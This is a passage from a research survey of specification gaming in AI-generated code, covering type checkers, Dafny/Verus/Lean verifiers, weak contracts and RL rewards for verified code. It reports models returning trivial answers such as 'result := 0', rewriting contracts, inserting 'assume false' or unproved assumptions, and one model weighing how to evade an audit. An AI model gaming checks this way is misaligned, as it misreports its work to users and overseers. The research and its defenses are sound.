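The availability of tests also seems to have affected type checking. Claude turned on TypeScript's strict mode, which adds extra checks across the whole project, in all three runs without tests but in only one of the six with them. In those six runs, it also wrote no tests of its own and left out the file needed to publish the library, so it may have skipped whatever the test suite didn't score rather than trying to avoid type errors. Leaving strict mode off still weakens type checking throughout the project, and a search for `any` wouldn't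 reveal it.

### What compiler errors were hiding

The largest collection of errors in typed code comes from smaller and mostly older models. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied programs that seven models wrote for 1,651 contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. They classified 86,726 failed programs, of which 52,669 didn't compile and 34,057 crashed or stopped with an error. They left out programs that ran normally but gave a wrong answer, so the study can't show how common well-typed wrong programs are.

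The table shows the results for several kinds of compilation error after a model saw the error and tried again.

| Error in the first attempt | Still there | Gone, but tests fail | All tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
| Rust ownership rules | 33.6% | 53.5% | 12.9% |
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| No public class (Java) | 2.2% | 83.7% | 14.1% |

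When a model removed a type error, the new program passed its tests only about 12% of the time. In the type-constrained decoding experiments, about a third of the programs that newly compiled were correct. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the problems differ and some programs in the "gone, but tests fail" column may have had a different compilation error.

The last row helps explain the low success rate. Java requires a public class in these files, and adding one doesn't affect how the program solves the problem. The models nearly always added the class, but only 14% of the programs then passed. Most of the others were presumably wrong from the start, with residual errors that the compilation error had hidden.

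The language also affects which mistakes become visible. Exceeding the largest number a variable can hold accounts for 44% of run-time errors in Rust, but only 4% to 5% in the other three languages. Rust stops the program when this happens during testing. The others usually continue with a wrong number, so the same mistake produces a wrong answer, which Nogueira and colleagues didn't count. A language with more checks can therefore appear to cause more errors when it is only reporting more of them.

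The number of compilation errors also varies between models. In C++ with the standard prompt, GPT-oss 120B, the most recent of the seven, had 102 compilation errors, compared with 2,486 for Qwen2.5 14B. As models improve, a type constraint has fewer errors to remove.

### The same agent with and without types

No published study seems to have measured how often the same agent games the same tasks in both a typed and an untyped language, though several come close.

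SpecBench has tasks in both statically and dynamically typed languages, but each task uses only one language. Fourteen are in Python, one is in Go, and the rest are in C. None of the Python reference solutions is longer than 20,000 lines, while every task of 25,000 lines or more is in C or Go. The worst gaps between visible and hidden test scores grow by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length, so a comparison between languages would mostly reflect differences in task length.

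In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Endoh gave Claude Code with Opus 4.6 the same task in 15 set-ups. In March 2026, the agent built a small version of Git, a tool that tracks changes to files, 20 times in each set-up. Three pairs of set-ups differ mainly in whether the code has to pass a type checker.

| Without a type checker → with one | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
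| JavaScript → TypeScript | 81 → 133 seconds | $0.39 → $0.62 |
| Python → Python with mypy | 75 → 125 seconds | $0.38 → $0.57 |
| Ruby → Ruby with Steep | 73 → 187 seconds | $0.36 → $0.84 |

All six set-ups passed every test in all 20 trials, but the agent could see the tests and had instructions to make them pass. A lookup table would also have passed, and Endoh, who helps develop Ruby, didn't analyse all of the code in detail. The experiment measures the overhead of type checking on a small task, not whether type checking reduces specification gaming.

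*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) instead counts how often an agent's work needed fixing later. While the agent ran on a Claude Opus model, 20 of 48 changes made mainly in TypeScript were fixes (42%), compared with 46 of 95 in Python (48%). After a switch to a weaker local model, the shares rose to 63% and 87%. The paper's explanation for the lower TypeScript shares is that the compiler catches some errors before the agent submits its code. However, neither difference between the languages is statistically significant, and the agent did different work in each. The count also leaves out errors that nobody has noticed yet.

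A direct test could use Endoh's pairs. Researchers would give an agent the same task and visible tests in JavaScript and in strict TypeScript, and keep a second set of tests hidden. They would count escape hatches separately and read the programs that did much worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, to tell gaming from ordinary mistakes.

Claude Code hardcoded about 2% of its solutions in EvilGenie. Researchers would need about 2,300 runs in each of two languages to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level. At Endoh's prices, the runs would cost around $2,300 in total. Checking up to 4,600 programs for cheating would be a bigger obstacle.

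## Audits of formally verified code: how much the specifications say

TypeScript accepts `return []` as a sorting function because the function's type doesn't require the output to be in order. The programming language Dafny also lets a function have a contract, and its verifier accepts the function only if it can prove that the code meets the contract on every permitted input. A contract can express the whole task, as the strictest of the refinement types for sorting did. How much of the task it expresses depends on who writes it, and language models now often write both the contract and the code.

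### A contract for the largest number in a list

This Dafny method returns the largest number in a list.

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m in nums
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= m
{
  m := nums[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |nums|
    invariant m in nums
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> nums[i] <= m
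  {
    if nums[k] > m { m := nums[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which the caller must guarantee. Here it rules out an empty list. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the method must guarantee. They state that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. Without the second postcondition, the method could return the first element of any list, and without the first postcondition, it could return a number larger than everything in the list. With neither, the verifier would accept a body that contains only `m := 0`.

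The verifier can't run the method on every possible list, so it analyzes a single pass through the loop. The `invariant` lines state what must be true before and after each pass.

1. Before the first pass, `m` is the first element, so it is in the list and no smaller than the one element checked so far.
2. Suppose the invariants hold before some pass. If the next element is larger than `m`, the code copies it into `m`, and otherwise `m` stays the same. Either way, `m` is still in the list and no smaller than any element checked so far.
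3. The loop stops when `k` reaches the length of the list. The last invariant then covers the whole list, which gives the second postcondition.

Dafny turns each step into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, which looks for values that would make the step fail. If the solver proves there are none, the step holds for every list. Dafny also has to prove that the loop ends, which it does here because the number of unchecked elements shrinks on each pass.

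The verifier rejects a correct method if its invariants are missing or too weak. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats writing the program and writing the proof as separate tasks for a model.

Verus checks contracts on Rust code in much the same way. In Lean, the programmer or model writes the proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks it.

### When the verifier has almost nothing to prove

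Researchers often report how many of a model's programs the verifier accepts. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that this number mixes up three questions:

- Does the verifier accept the program?
- Does the program's contract refer to the specification, meaning the separate file that defines what a correct result is?
- Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

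The researchers reproduced a pipeline that Yue Li and colleagues published in 2025, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. Claude writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and the software translates it into Python. To answer the second question, the researchers wrote a quick automatic check that requires at least one postcondition to mention a condition or function defined in the specification file.

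The table shows the results for ten attempts at each problem. The middle two rows are shares of the programs that the verifier accepted, and the other two are shares of all attempts.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Has any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Has one that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
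| Passes the tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, the verifier proved only basic properties, such as that loops end and the code never reads past the end of a list.

The prompt encouraged this with an example from Li and colleagues, in which the method has no postcondition and the expected results appear as `expect` statements in a separate part of the program. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Claude's programs had the same structure. Vempaty and colleagues didn't isolate the prompt's effect, but a model that follows the prompt's example isn't gaming anything. The result shows that the acceptance rate is uninformative for this pipeline.

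The last row of the table supports that reading. Most of the HumanEval programs were correct even though their contracts were empty, so Claude was doing the task. The share of programs that passed their tests fell by 37 percentage points from the easiest benchmark to the hardest, while the acceptance rate fell by only 7.

Programs with a postcondition passed their tests less often than programs without one, by 14 points on HumanEval. Claude may have written more contracts for harder problems, so the gap doesn't show that writing them makes code worse. Models in the decoding experiments may likewise have made more type errors on harder problems.

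The automatic check is a rough guide to a contract's quality. The contract for `Max` above would fail because it states its conditions directly instead of naming one from another file, while a contract that names an empty condition would pass.

### Verified programs that fail their tests

Here is a version of `Max` that gets past both the verifier and the automatic check, adapted from an example by Vempaty and colleagues.

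```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{ m := 0; }
```

The condition in `MaxCorrect` only requires a nonnegative number, though the name suggests a full specification. The method returns 0 for the list `[5, 3, 7]`, and the proof is valid.

The researchers used their own pipeline, VCG, to see how often specifications fall short. One agent splits the problem into components, and others write the specifications, the code and the proofs. VCG runs the automatic check on every component, so all of its verified code has a contract tied to a specification. It then translates the code into Rust.

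On MBPP-Rust, VCG fully verified 1,080 of 2,080 attempts, and 124 of those (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, a benchmark for verified Rust, it fully verified 1,545 of 6,870 attempts, and 229 of those (14.82%) failed.

If a program provably meets its contract and still gives the wrong answer, the contract must allow that answer. The contract might be too weak, as in `MaxCorrect`, or describe a different task. Its precondition might also exclude the test's input, in which case the contract doesn't constrain the result.

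But this argument holds only if everything else worked. The expected answer in the test might be wrong, the translation from Dafny to Rust might have changed the program's behaviour, or the program might have run out of time. Vempaty and colleagues don't rank these causes, so 11.48% and 14.82% are upper limits on the share of verified programs that failed a test because of a bad specification.

A failed test also can't show that the model gamed the verifier. The same model wrote the specification and the code, so if it misread the problem, both would contain the same mistake and the proof would still succeed. To look for gaming, researchers could compare each specification's first draft with the version the verifier accepted. If the specifications often got weaker after failed proofs, that would suggest the repair loop favours specifications that are easy to satisfy.

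Passing the tests doesn't show that the contract is strong, either. VeriContest checks this more directly with Post2Exe, which turns the postcondition into a runnable program and tests whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. `MaxCorrect` would fail because it accepts 0 as the maximum of `[5, 3, 7]`. The table combines Post2Exe with the hidden tests and VeriContest's other checks.

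| VCG's verified programs on VeriContest | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fail hidden tests | 229 | 14.8% |
| Pass hidden tests, fail at least one other check | 781 | 50.6% |
| Pass everything | 535 | 34.6% |

The other checks cover preconditions, code and proofs as well as postconditions. The 781 programs in the middle row had already passed tests and a verifier, so most of them probably failed because of their contracts. If so, bad contracts were several times as common as bad programs. A weak contract does little damage while the model is trying to solve the problem anyway, but it would offer little protection against a model that wasn't trying to solve it.

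To avoid weak contracts, Breen and colleagues supplied the contracts themselves. They translated 250 competition problems into Dafny, reviewed each contract against the original problem, and had their AxDafny agent write the code and proofs. The agent produced verified programs for 127 of the 200 easy and medium problems. When the researchers translated those programs into Python and ran the original tests, 38 passed. The other 89 all ran out of time or memory rather than giving a wrong answer.

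Dafny's translation to Python is partly to blame, because it can produce slow code. But the contracts also set no limit on running time, and a slow, simple algorithm is often easier to verify than a fast one. The verifier could have favoured slow programs in this way without the model intending anything. (Some of the programs that ran out of time might also have given wrong answers if they had finished.)

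### Getting past a verifier

Verifiers also have ways to skip proofs. In Dafny, `assume` makes the verifier treat a statement as true without proof. Since anything follows from a contradiction, `assume false` lets the verifier "prove" any postcondition. The attribute `{:verify false}` turns verification off for a piece of code. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof.

AxDafny guards against these in three steps. It first checks that all the original preconditions and postconditions remain, because an agent could otherwise delete the hard ones. It then searches the text for escape hatches. Finally, another language model checks for subtler tricks, such as rewriting a condition that the contract uses to make it always true.

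*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models take such routes on 77 textbook algorithms, each with matching contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Each model wrote code and proofs and could revise them after seeing the verifier's errors, for up to 8 rounds with GPT-5.3 Codex and 15 with Gemini 3 Flash. A language model then judged whether each verified program implemented the requested algorithm. The counts below come from the published percentages.

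| Model | Language | Verified | Also approved by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Dafny | 38 | 33 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Verus | 11 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Lean | 18 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Dafny | 43 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Verus | 20 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Lean | 7 | 6 |

The judge rejected 30 of the 137 verified programs, or 22%. Some cheated, for example by assuming a contradiction. Others used a simpler algorithm than the prompt asked for, such as a version of union-find (a method for tracking which items belong to the same group) without the step that makes it fast. Both fit the introduction's definition of specification gaming, since the verifier accepts a program that the user didn't want. A text search can catch statements that let a program bypass the proof, but ruling out slower algorithms requires a contract that covers running time. Without that, a sorting contract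 accepts bubble sort as readily as merge sort.

The published totals don't separate the two, and the judge can make mistakes. Some of the simpler algorithms may also come from a model losing track of an instruction rather than gaming the specification. Even so, this is more direct evidence of gaming than the pass rates from the decoding experiments, because the judge examined the programs.

### Mistakes in the reference contracts

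Some benchmarks score a model's contract as well as its code and proof. *CLEVER* (2025) introduced one with 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. The model reads a description in English and writes a contract in Lean, then proves that its contract is equivalent to a hidden human-written one. It also writes the program and proves that the program meets the human-written contract. The best systems in the paper completed all four steps for one problem.

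In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran newer agents on CLEVER, and the best result rose to 59 of 161 problems. They also found that faulty human-written contracts were a large part of what held the agents back. In 80 of the 161 problems, the human-written contract was arguably wrong, for instance because it contradicted the description. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. On problems without such faults, the best agent completed the whole task up to 96% of the time.

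The Software Foundations textbook suggests proving two versions of a specification equivalent as a safeguard, and doing so here exposed mistakes by people. But thirteen more descriptions had a second reasonable reading, and models scored this way got no credit for choosing it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote contracts that the audit counted as valid for nearly all 161 problems, but could prove only about two-fifths of them equivalent to the human version. The agents themselves judged validity, and the researchers inspected Claude's work. An equivalence proof can also succeed when both contracts are useless, because two contracts that no program can satisfy are equivalent.

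VERINA, another Lean benchmark that scores all three parts, mostly tests a model's contract on examples instead of requiring an equivalence proof. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* that their system's contracts had the right meaning for 97.4% of VERINA's problems. They also found faults in about 10% of the reference contracts in VERINA and CLEVER.

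Their worked example shows how small such a fault can be. The task is to decide whether a list was sorted and then rotated, like `[3, 4, 1, 2]`. A model's draft contract required the list to have this property if the result is true, but required nothing if the result is false, so a program that always answers "false" satisfies it. Replacing "if" with "if and only if", a single symbol in Lean, fixes the contract. The researchers' software caught the mistake by taking an input with a known answer and looking for a different answer that the contract would also accept.

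Random tests of this kind are easy to run but miss many faults. They flagged 18 of CLEVER's contracts, while the audit by Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80.

Other benchmarks supply the contract and score only the code and proof. The largest is the 2025 vericoding benchmark, with more than 12,000 tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Models solved over 80% of its Dafny tasks that year, but *AlgoVeri* argues that easy tasks inflate such figures. For some tasks, the contract requires only that the program stay within array bounds, which a useless program can also do. On *AlgoVeri*'s own problems, the best Dafny result after the judge's review was 43%.

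Newer models are better at writing proofs. In *AutoSpec* (2026), a Lean benchmark from November, agents receive the program and its specification and have to write only the proof. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of the 159 tasks. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but the errors in CLEVER and VERINA support their claim.

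### Proving that 123 libraries don't crash

Choosing what to prove is easier when the goal is narrow. Ruling out crashes and memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, is a good example because attackers can exploit them whatever the program is for. Developers look for these bugs by fuzzing, in which a small test program passes huge numbers of random inputs to a library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries.

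In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specializes in formal methods, announced that Claude had replaced such tests with proofs for 123 of these libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the project, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the bounds:

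- The proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points, which are the places where a test program passes data to a library.
- For any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
- This holds in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The test programs are single-threaded.

The proofs cover every possible input under 64 MB, while a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, but nobody has to read them, because the Rocq proof checker can check them.

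The proofs generally don't show that a library gives the right answers. An image decoder that turned every file into a blank picture could satisfy the same conditions. The proofs also cover any assertion about the result in a fuzz test, such as that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. They don't cover code that the fuzz tests never reach or versions of the libraries compiled for other processors.

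A narrow specification is much less risky here than in the earlier examples because the libraries already existed. Claude can satisfy a weak contract for a new function by writing a useless one that is easy to verify, but it can't make a proof about existing code easier by changing what the code does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a proxy safe to optimize under a similar condition, that whatever the proxy leaves out stays fixed. The bug fixes are the exception, since a patch could remove a crash by removing a feature. Running a library's ordinary tests before and after each patch would catch many such cases.

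Formally verified software can still contain errors in the parts its proofs don't cover. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, and a later attempt to break it by fuzzing. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the library's own code but uncovered two bugs. Both were in parts that the proofs didn't cover, so they are residual errors in the sense used for type constraints.

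Researchers have also proved more ambitious properties of existing code. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the software behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One of these is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, and Lean's kernel checked them against a specification that people had approved. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and a description of how the processor behaves, and the kernel can't check whether these lines are correct. If one of them misstated what forward secrecy means, the proofs could still pass.

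## Training experiments: rewarding code for passing a verifier

A weak contract does little harm if a model tries to do the task anyway, as Claude mostly did in the Dafny audits. Training a model to pass the verifier could change this, because it reinforces every program that meets the contract, even one that doesn't do the task.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters. The model trained with GRPO on 618 programming exercises in Dafny, and another 265 served for validation. Each exercise had a description in English, a contract, and an empty method for the model to fill in. The rewards were:

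- 1 for a program that compiled and passed the verifier
- 0.1 for a program that compiled but didn't pass the verifier
- 0 for anything else

A program also got a reward of 0 if its preconditions or postconditions differed from the originals, or if it used a known way of bypassing the verifier, such as `assume false`. These checks ran from the first training step, so such programs were never rewarded. Training used no KL penalty.

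The average reward on the validation exercises rose from 0.022 to 0.581 in 430 steps. At the start, the model almost never passed the verifier. By the end, it passed between 53% and 58% of the time. The range is uncertain because a program that compiles but fails the verifier still earns 0.1. If all the failing programs compiled, the share that passed, *v*, satisfies *v* + 0.1(1 − *v*) = 0.581, which gives 53%. If none of them compiled, *v* is 58%.

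### A packing problem with the answer zero

Tan then read the programs that the model had written for five of the validation exercises at each checkpoint. They had become short, and they changed little from one checkpoint to the next. One exercise, called Cowbell Packing, had a contract that only required the result not to be negative. Here it is with the model's solution, with some names changed and the precondition on the inputs left out:

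```dafny
method PackCowbells(bells: int, boxes: int, sizes: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The verifier correctly accepts this program, and the check for altered contracts also passes it because the contract is unchanged. It is still specification gaming by the definition in the introduction, since the exercise was about packing cowbells and the program gets full marks without examining them.

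In another exercise, the method had to compute a farm's remaining usable area. The contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a helper function whose full definition was in the prompt. The model's solution was to call the helper.

Tan counts both solutions as specification hacking, but only the cowbell program fails to do its task. The other returns the right answer for every valid input by calling a helper in the file, and a programmer who found that helper would probably call it too. A user would have no complaint about that program, but the model learned very little from the reward because the exercise already contained the solution.

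Training can favour a program like `result := 0` even when a real solution would earn the same reward. To earn it, a real solution must compile, and Dafny must prove that its loops end and that it never reads past the end of a list. Suppose one of eight programs returns zero and the other seven are real attempts that compile but fail one of these proofs. The average reward is 0.21. GRPO gives the zero program an advantage of 2.65 and each real attempt −0.38, even if all seven would compute the right answer.

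The odds relation from the theory section limits how far filtering can raise the odds of gaming. The limit was a factor of 1.25 in the type-checking example, where 80% of honest programs passed, but it rises to 20 if only 5% of a model's honest attempts pass a verifier. A verifier is therefore a riskier filter than a type checker when the contract is weak and the model is bad at proofs, because it discards most honest attempts and keeps the trivial programs.

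### Removing the weak contracts

To remove such exercises, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate every Dafny task in the vericoding benchmark on how well the contract matched the description, how much of the solution the contract leaked, and how hard the task was. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, including only 29% of those from APPS, the collection of exercises used in the first run, compared with 58% of the others.

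A 7B model was then trained on the filtered tasks. The table compares the two runs on held-out tasks. The shares are ranges, calculated as above, assuming that the second run also gave a reward of 0.1 for compiling.

| | Before training | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, average reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| First run, share that passed | 0–2% | 53–58% | 49–54% |
| Filtered run, average reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
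| Filtered run, share that passed | under 1% | 16–25% | 0–10% |

The lower rewards fit the idea that the first model had relied heavily on weak contracts. But the filter also removed easy tasks, the second set drew on more sources, and the model had to answer in a different format. The gap between 0.581 and 0.247 therefore doesn't measure how much of the first reward came from gaming.

The fall from 0.247 to 0.097 happened within 30 steps. Overfitting doesn't explain it, because the reward on the training tasks also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090. A model whose programs all compiled but never passed the verifier would have earned 0.1, so a reward of 0.090 is possible without any verified programs.

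Tan points to a shortage of tasks with mixed results, since under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of programs that all pass or all fail. If each program passes with probability *p*, a group of eight has mixed results with probability 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. That is 94% when *p* is 30%, but 8% when *p* is 1%. Filtering removed tasks that the model could pass for bad reasons, and many of the remaining tasks were too hard for it to learn from.

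A follow-up experiment gave a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, up to four attempts at each filtered task and showed it the verifier's error messages between attempts. The share of held-out tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 32.5%, and ended at 31.1%. The error messages seem to have helped little within a given task, because 87 of the 90 successes in the validation logs came on the first attempt.

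In 293 of the 558 logged training runs that began with a failure, the model later replaced its program with an empty or nearly empty one. An empty method that compiled still earned a reward of 0.1, so this might be a small case of the gaming that appears when code earns a reward just for compiling. The model might equally have done this because it couldn't fix the proof.

### Was this displacement?

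We can't tell from the first run whether the checks displaced specification gaming, because Tan didn't train a model without them. The result looks like displacement, since the checks stopped the model from changing contracts and it earned the reward by exploiting weak ones. But returning zero would have earned the full reward without the checks too, so we don't know whether they made it any more common. Testing this would require training with and without the checks and comparing the number of trivial programs.

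The thesis also doesn't establish how often the model gamed contracts. Its five logged exercises, out of 265, show only that the model gamed some. Tan defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that alter the contract or use an escape hatch. The cowbell program is a strict success by that definition, so a model could exploit weak contracts and still have a hack rate of zero.

The model's size also matters. It could barely write Dafny when training started, so training had few honest successes to reinforce. The 7B model in the GPU-kernel experiments had the same problem.

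Even if the checks moved some gaming elsewhere, they probably reduced it overall, because an assumption that makes the verifier accept any code works on every task, while returning zero works only where the contract allows it.

### Models that assume what they should prove

Other researchers have seen models use the escape hatches that Tan blocked. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, Di, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write Rust programs with contracts and proofs, ran the Verus verifier on them, and trained the next version of the model on the programs that passed. Smaller models in particular tended to get past the verifier without proving anything. The models did this most often by changing the contract, for instance by making the caller guarantee something the function was supposed to guarantee. They also added unproved assumptions.

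Some of the programs contained a loop that never ended. Anything after such a loop counted as proved, because the program never reached it. Verus has since closed this gap by requiring a proof that each loop ends.

Di and colleagues removed all these programs automatically. They warn that without this step a model cheats more and more, although they give no rates. Their pipeline had no numerical reward, but training on the programs that passed was enough to create pressure to cheat.

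Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report rates in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. They trained five Qwen models, with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, as agents that could run a verifier and revise their programs for up to 20 turns. An audit checked every submission and could overrule the verifier. It failed any submission that changed the contract or contained an assumption that wasn't in the original task.

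Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on the Dafny tasks failed the audit, depending on the model. For the 35B model, the rate fell to nearly zero during training. Ma and colleagues describe the early failures as rewritten contracts and don't report a separate rate for assumptions in these runs. In a later experiment on repairing real Python projects, no submission failed the check for assumptions. The judge's rejections in *ALGOVERI* also don't separate assumptions from other faults.

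Some submissions failed the audit because of mistakes rather than gaming. In one task, the model was supposed to add only proof annotations, but it also rewrote a `for` loop as a `while` loop. Two turns later, it explained which invariant was missing and then submitted an empty program. The verifier reported success because an empty file contains nothing to prove. This looks more like a formatting mistake than an attempt to cheat, but a reward based on the verifier alone would have given the submission full credit. The 10% to 45% range is therefore an upper limit on gaming.

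### A refused assumption

One logged episode from the same experiments comes closer to showing displacement as it happens. The task came from a teaching exercise about contradictory contracts, which no program can honestly meet. One method must guarantee that 1 equals 2, and another must return a number whose square lies strictly between two given bounds, even when no such number exists.

The 35B model worked out that no suitable number existed. It then added an unproved assumption to get around this, and the verifier reported that every condition held. The audit rejected the submission, which scored −3, the lowest score an otherwise perfect submission can get. In its next turn, the model openly considered whether an assumption in another form would get past the check. It reached its response length limit before submitting anything else.

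This shows that a model can respond to a blocked shortcut by looking for a similar one. But it is a single case from step 20 of training. The task had no honest solution, and the environment had no action for reporting that a task was impossible.

Ma and colleagues set their scores so that searching for another shortcut wouldn't pay:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| complete proof, contract intact | 2 to 3 |
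| partial proof, contract intact | 0 to 1 |
| contract altered | −1 to 0 |
| nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| unproved assumption | −2 or lower |

The partial score depends on how many of the required conditions the program proves, such as its postconditions and the safety of its list accesses. The software counts these conditions before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by inventing easy ones, such as the loop invariant "true". This is better than giving 0.1 for compiling, because a trivial program earns little unless the contract itself is trivial.

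With this reward, the 35B model went from solving 66.1% of held-out Dafny programming tasks to 93.5%. With a reward of 1 for a sound proof and 0 for anything else, it solved only 71.0%. Neither reward gave credit for unproved assumptions, so this comparison doesn't show what the model would have done without the audit.

The experiment with Python projects partly tests whether verified programs were also useful. The agent had to write a small verified program capturing the behaviour a bug report asked for, and also fix the bug in the project. Over training, the share of verified programs rose from 76.1% to 87.2%, and the share of fixes that passed the project's hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. The gap between the two narrowed slightly, whereas it would have widened if the model had increasingly gamed the verifier. However, the hidden tests were also part of the reward, so they aren't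 an independent measure.

### Freezing the task

The simplest remedy is to compare the submission with the original task. Tan's first check compared only the preconditions and postconditions, ignoring differences in spacing. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version. In its experiments, Claude Opus agents had to prove properties of distributed systems, such as that a request eventually gets a reply, with no additional training.

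Their software parses the original and the submission, and requires everything that defines the task to be identical in both. This includes the definitions that the contract refers to, which AxDafny had a language model check. Another check rejects any new assumptions. A second model also reviews the proof, and the agent that writes proofs runs under a separate user account so that it can't approve its own work. The agents proved 3,094 of 5,160 properties from one translation method, and 492 of a sample of 500 from another.

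The check for assumptions misses any forbidden construct that is not on its list, a limit Ma and colleagues note in their own version. It can also be too strict. Strelbytska and colleagues found that some properties hold only under assumptions that the original description left out, and they have not yet solved the problem of deciding which of those are fair to add.

Their agents can also declare that a property is false, which is the option the model with the impossible contract needed. But an agent can misuse this option to avoid a hard proof, so the reviewing model is instructed to challenge the claim and retrace the argument. In one run it rejected such a claim, and the agent then proved the property.

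Freezing a task doesn't correct the flaws already in it, though. A specification such as `result >= 0` is still too weak, and a faithful proof about a badly translated system is still about the wrong system.

Strelbytska and colleagues did catch the most trivial cases by running the verifier on each translated task with an empty proof. They discarded the 145 tasks it accepted out of 6,070 from one translation method, and also removed 1,235 trivial tasks out of 13,608 from the other. A similar test for Tan's exercises would try a few constant answers, such as zero or an empty list, and drop any exercise whose contract accepts one of them even though the right answer varies with the input. This test would have caught the cowbell exercise with very little extra work.

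### Rewarding a contract for what it rejects

A more thorough approach is to measure how much a contract rules out. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write contracts for existing Dafny programs. Passing the verifier is a poor reward on its own, because every result satisfies the contract `ensures true`, so the verifier accepts it for any program.

SpecRL therefore runs the program on some inputs, records the outputs, and changes them into outputs the program can't produce. For example, suppose a method returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. One contract requires a non-empty list and a result at least as large as every element. A better one allows empty lists and also requires the result to come from the list when there are elements. The table shows how the two contracts treat four wrong outputs.

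| Input | Real output | Wrong output | First contract | Better contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

Both contracts pass the verifier, but the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.75. To get a full score, the model also has to specify what happens with an empty list. The first contract accepts 99 for the empty list because its precondition excludes that input, and a contract doesn't restrict the output for inputs it excludes. A model therefore can't do well by writing a precondition that no input meets, since the contract would accept every wrong output and score zero.

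The verifier must still prove that a program meets its contract before the contract gets credit for rejecting wrong outputs, so a model can't earn that credit with a contract that rejects everything. On a benchmark of programs unlike those in training, a 7B model trained this way beat the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on examples, with relative gains of 49.96% in verification success and 26.46% in the share of wrong outputs rejected.

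A narrow contract could still score high. For example, "If the input is [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the output is 5" is true of the program and rejects the first three wrong outputs, but it describes only one input. The model doesn't see the tests when it writes a contract, which makes this sort of cheating harder. Huang and colleagues also have a language model look for weaknesses that the tests miss and add tests for them.

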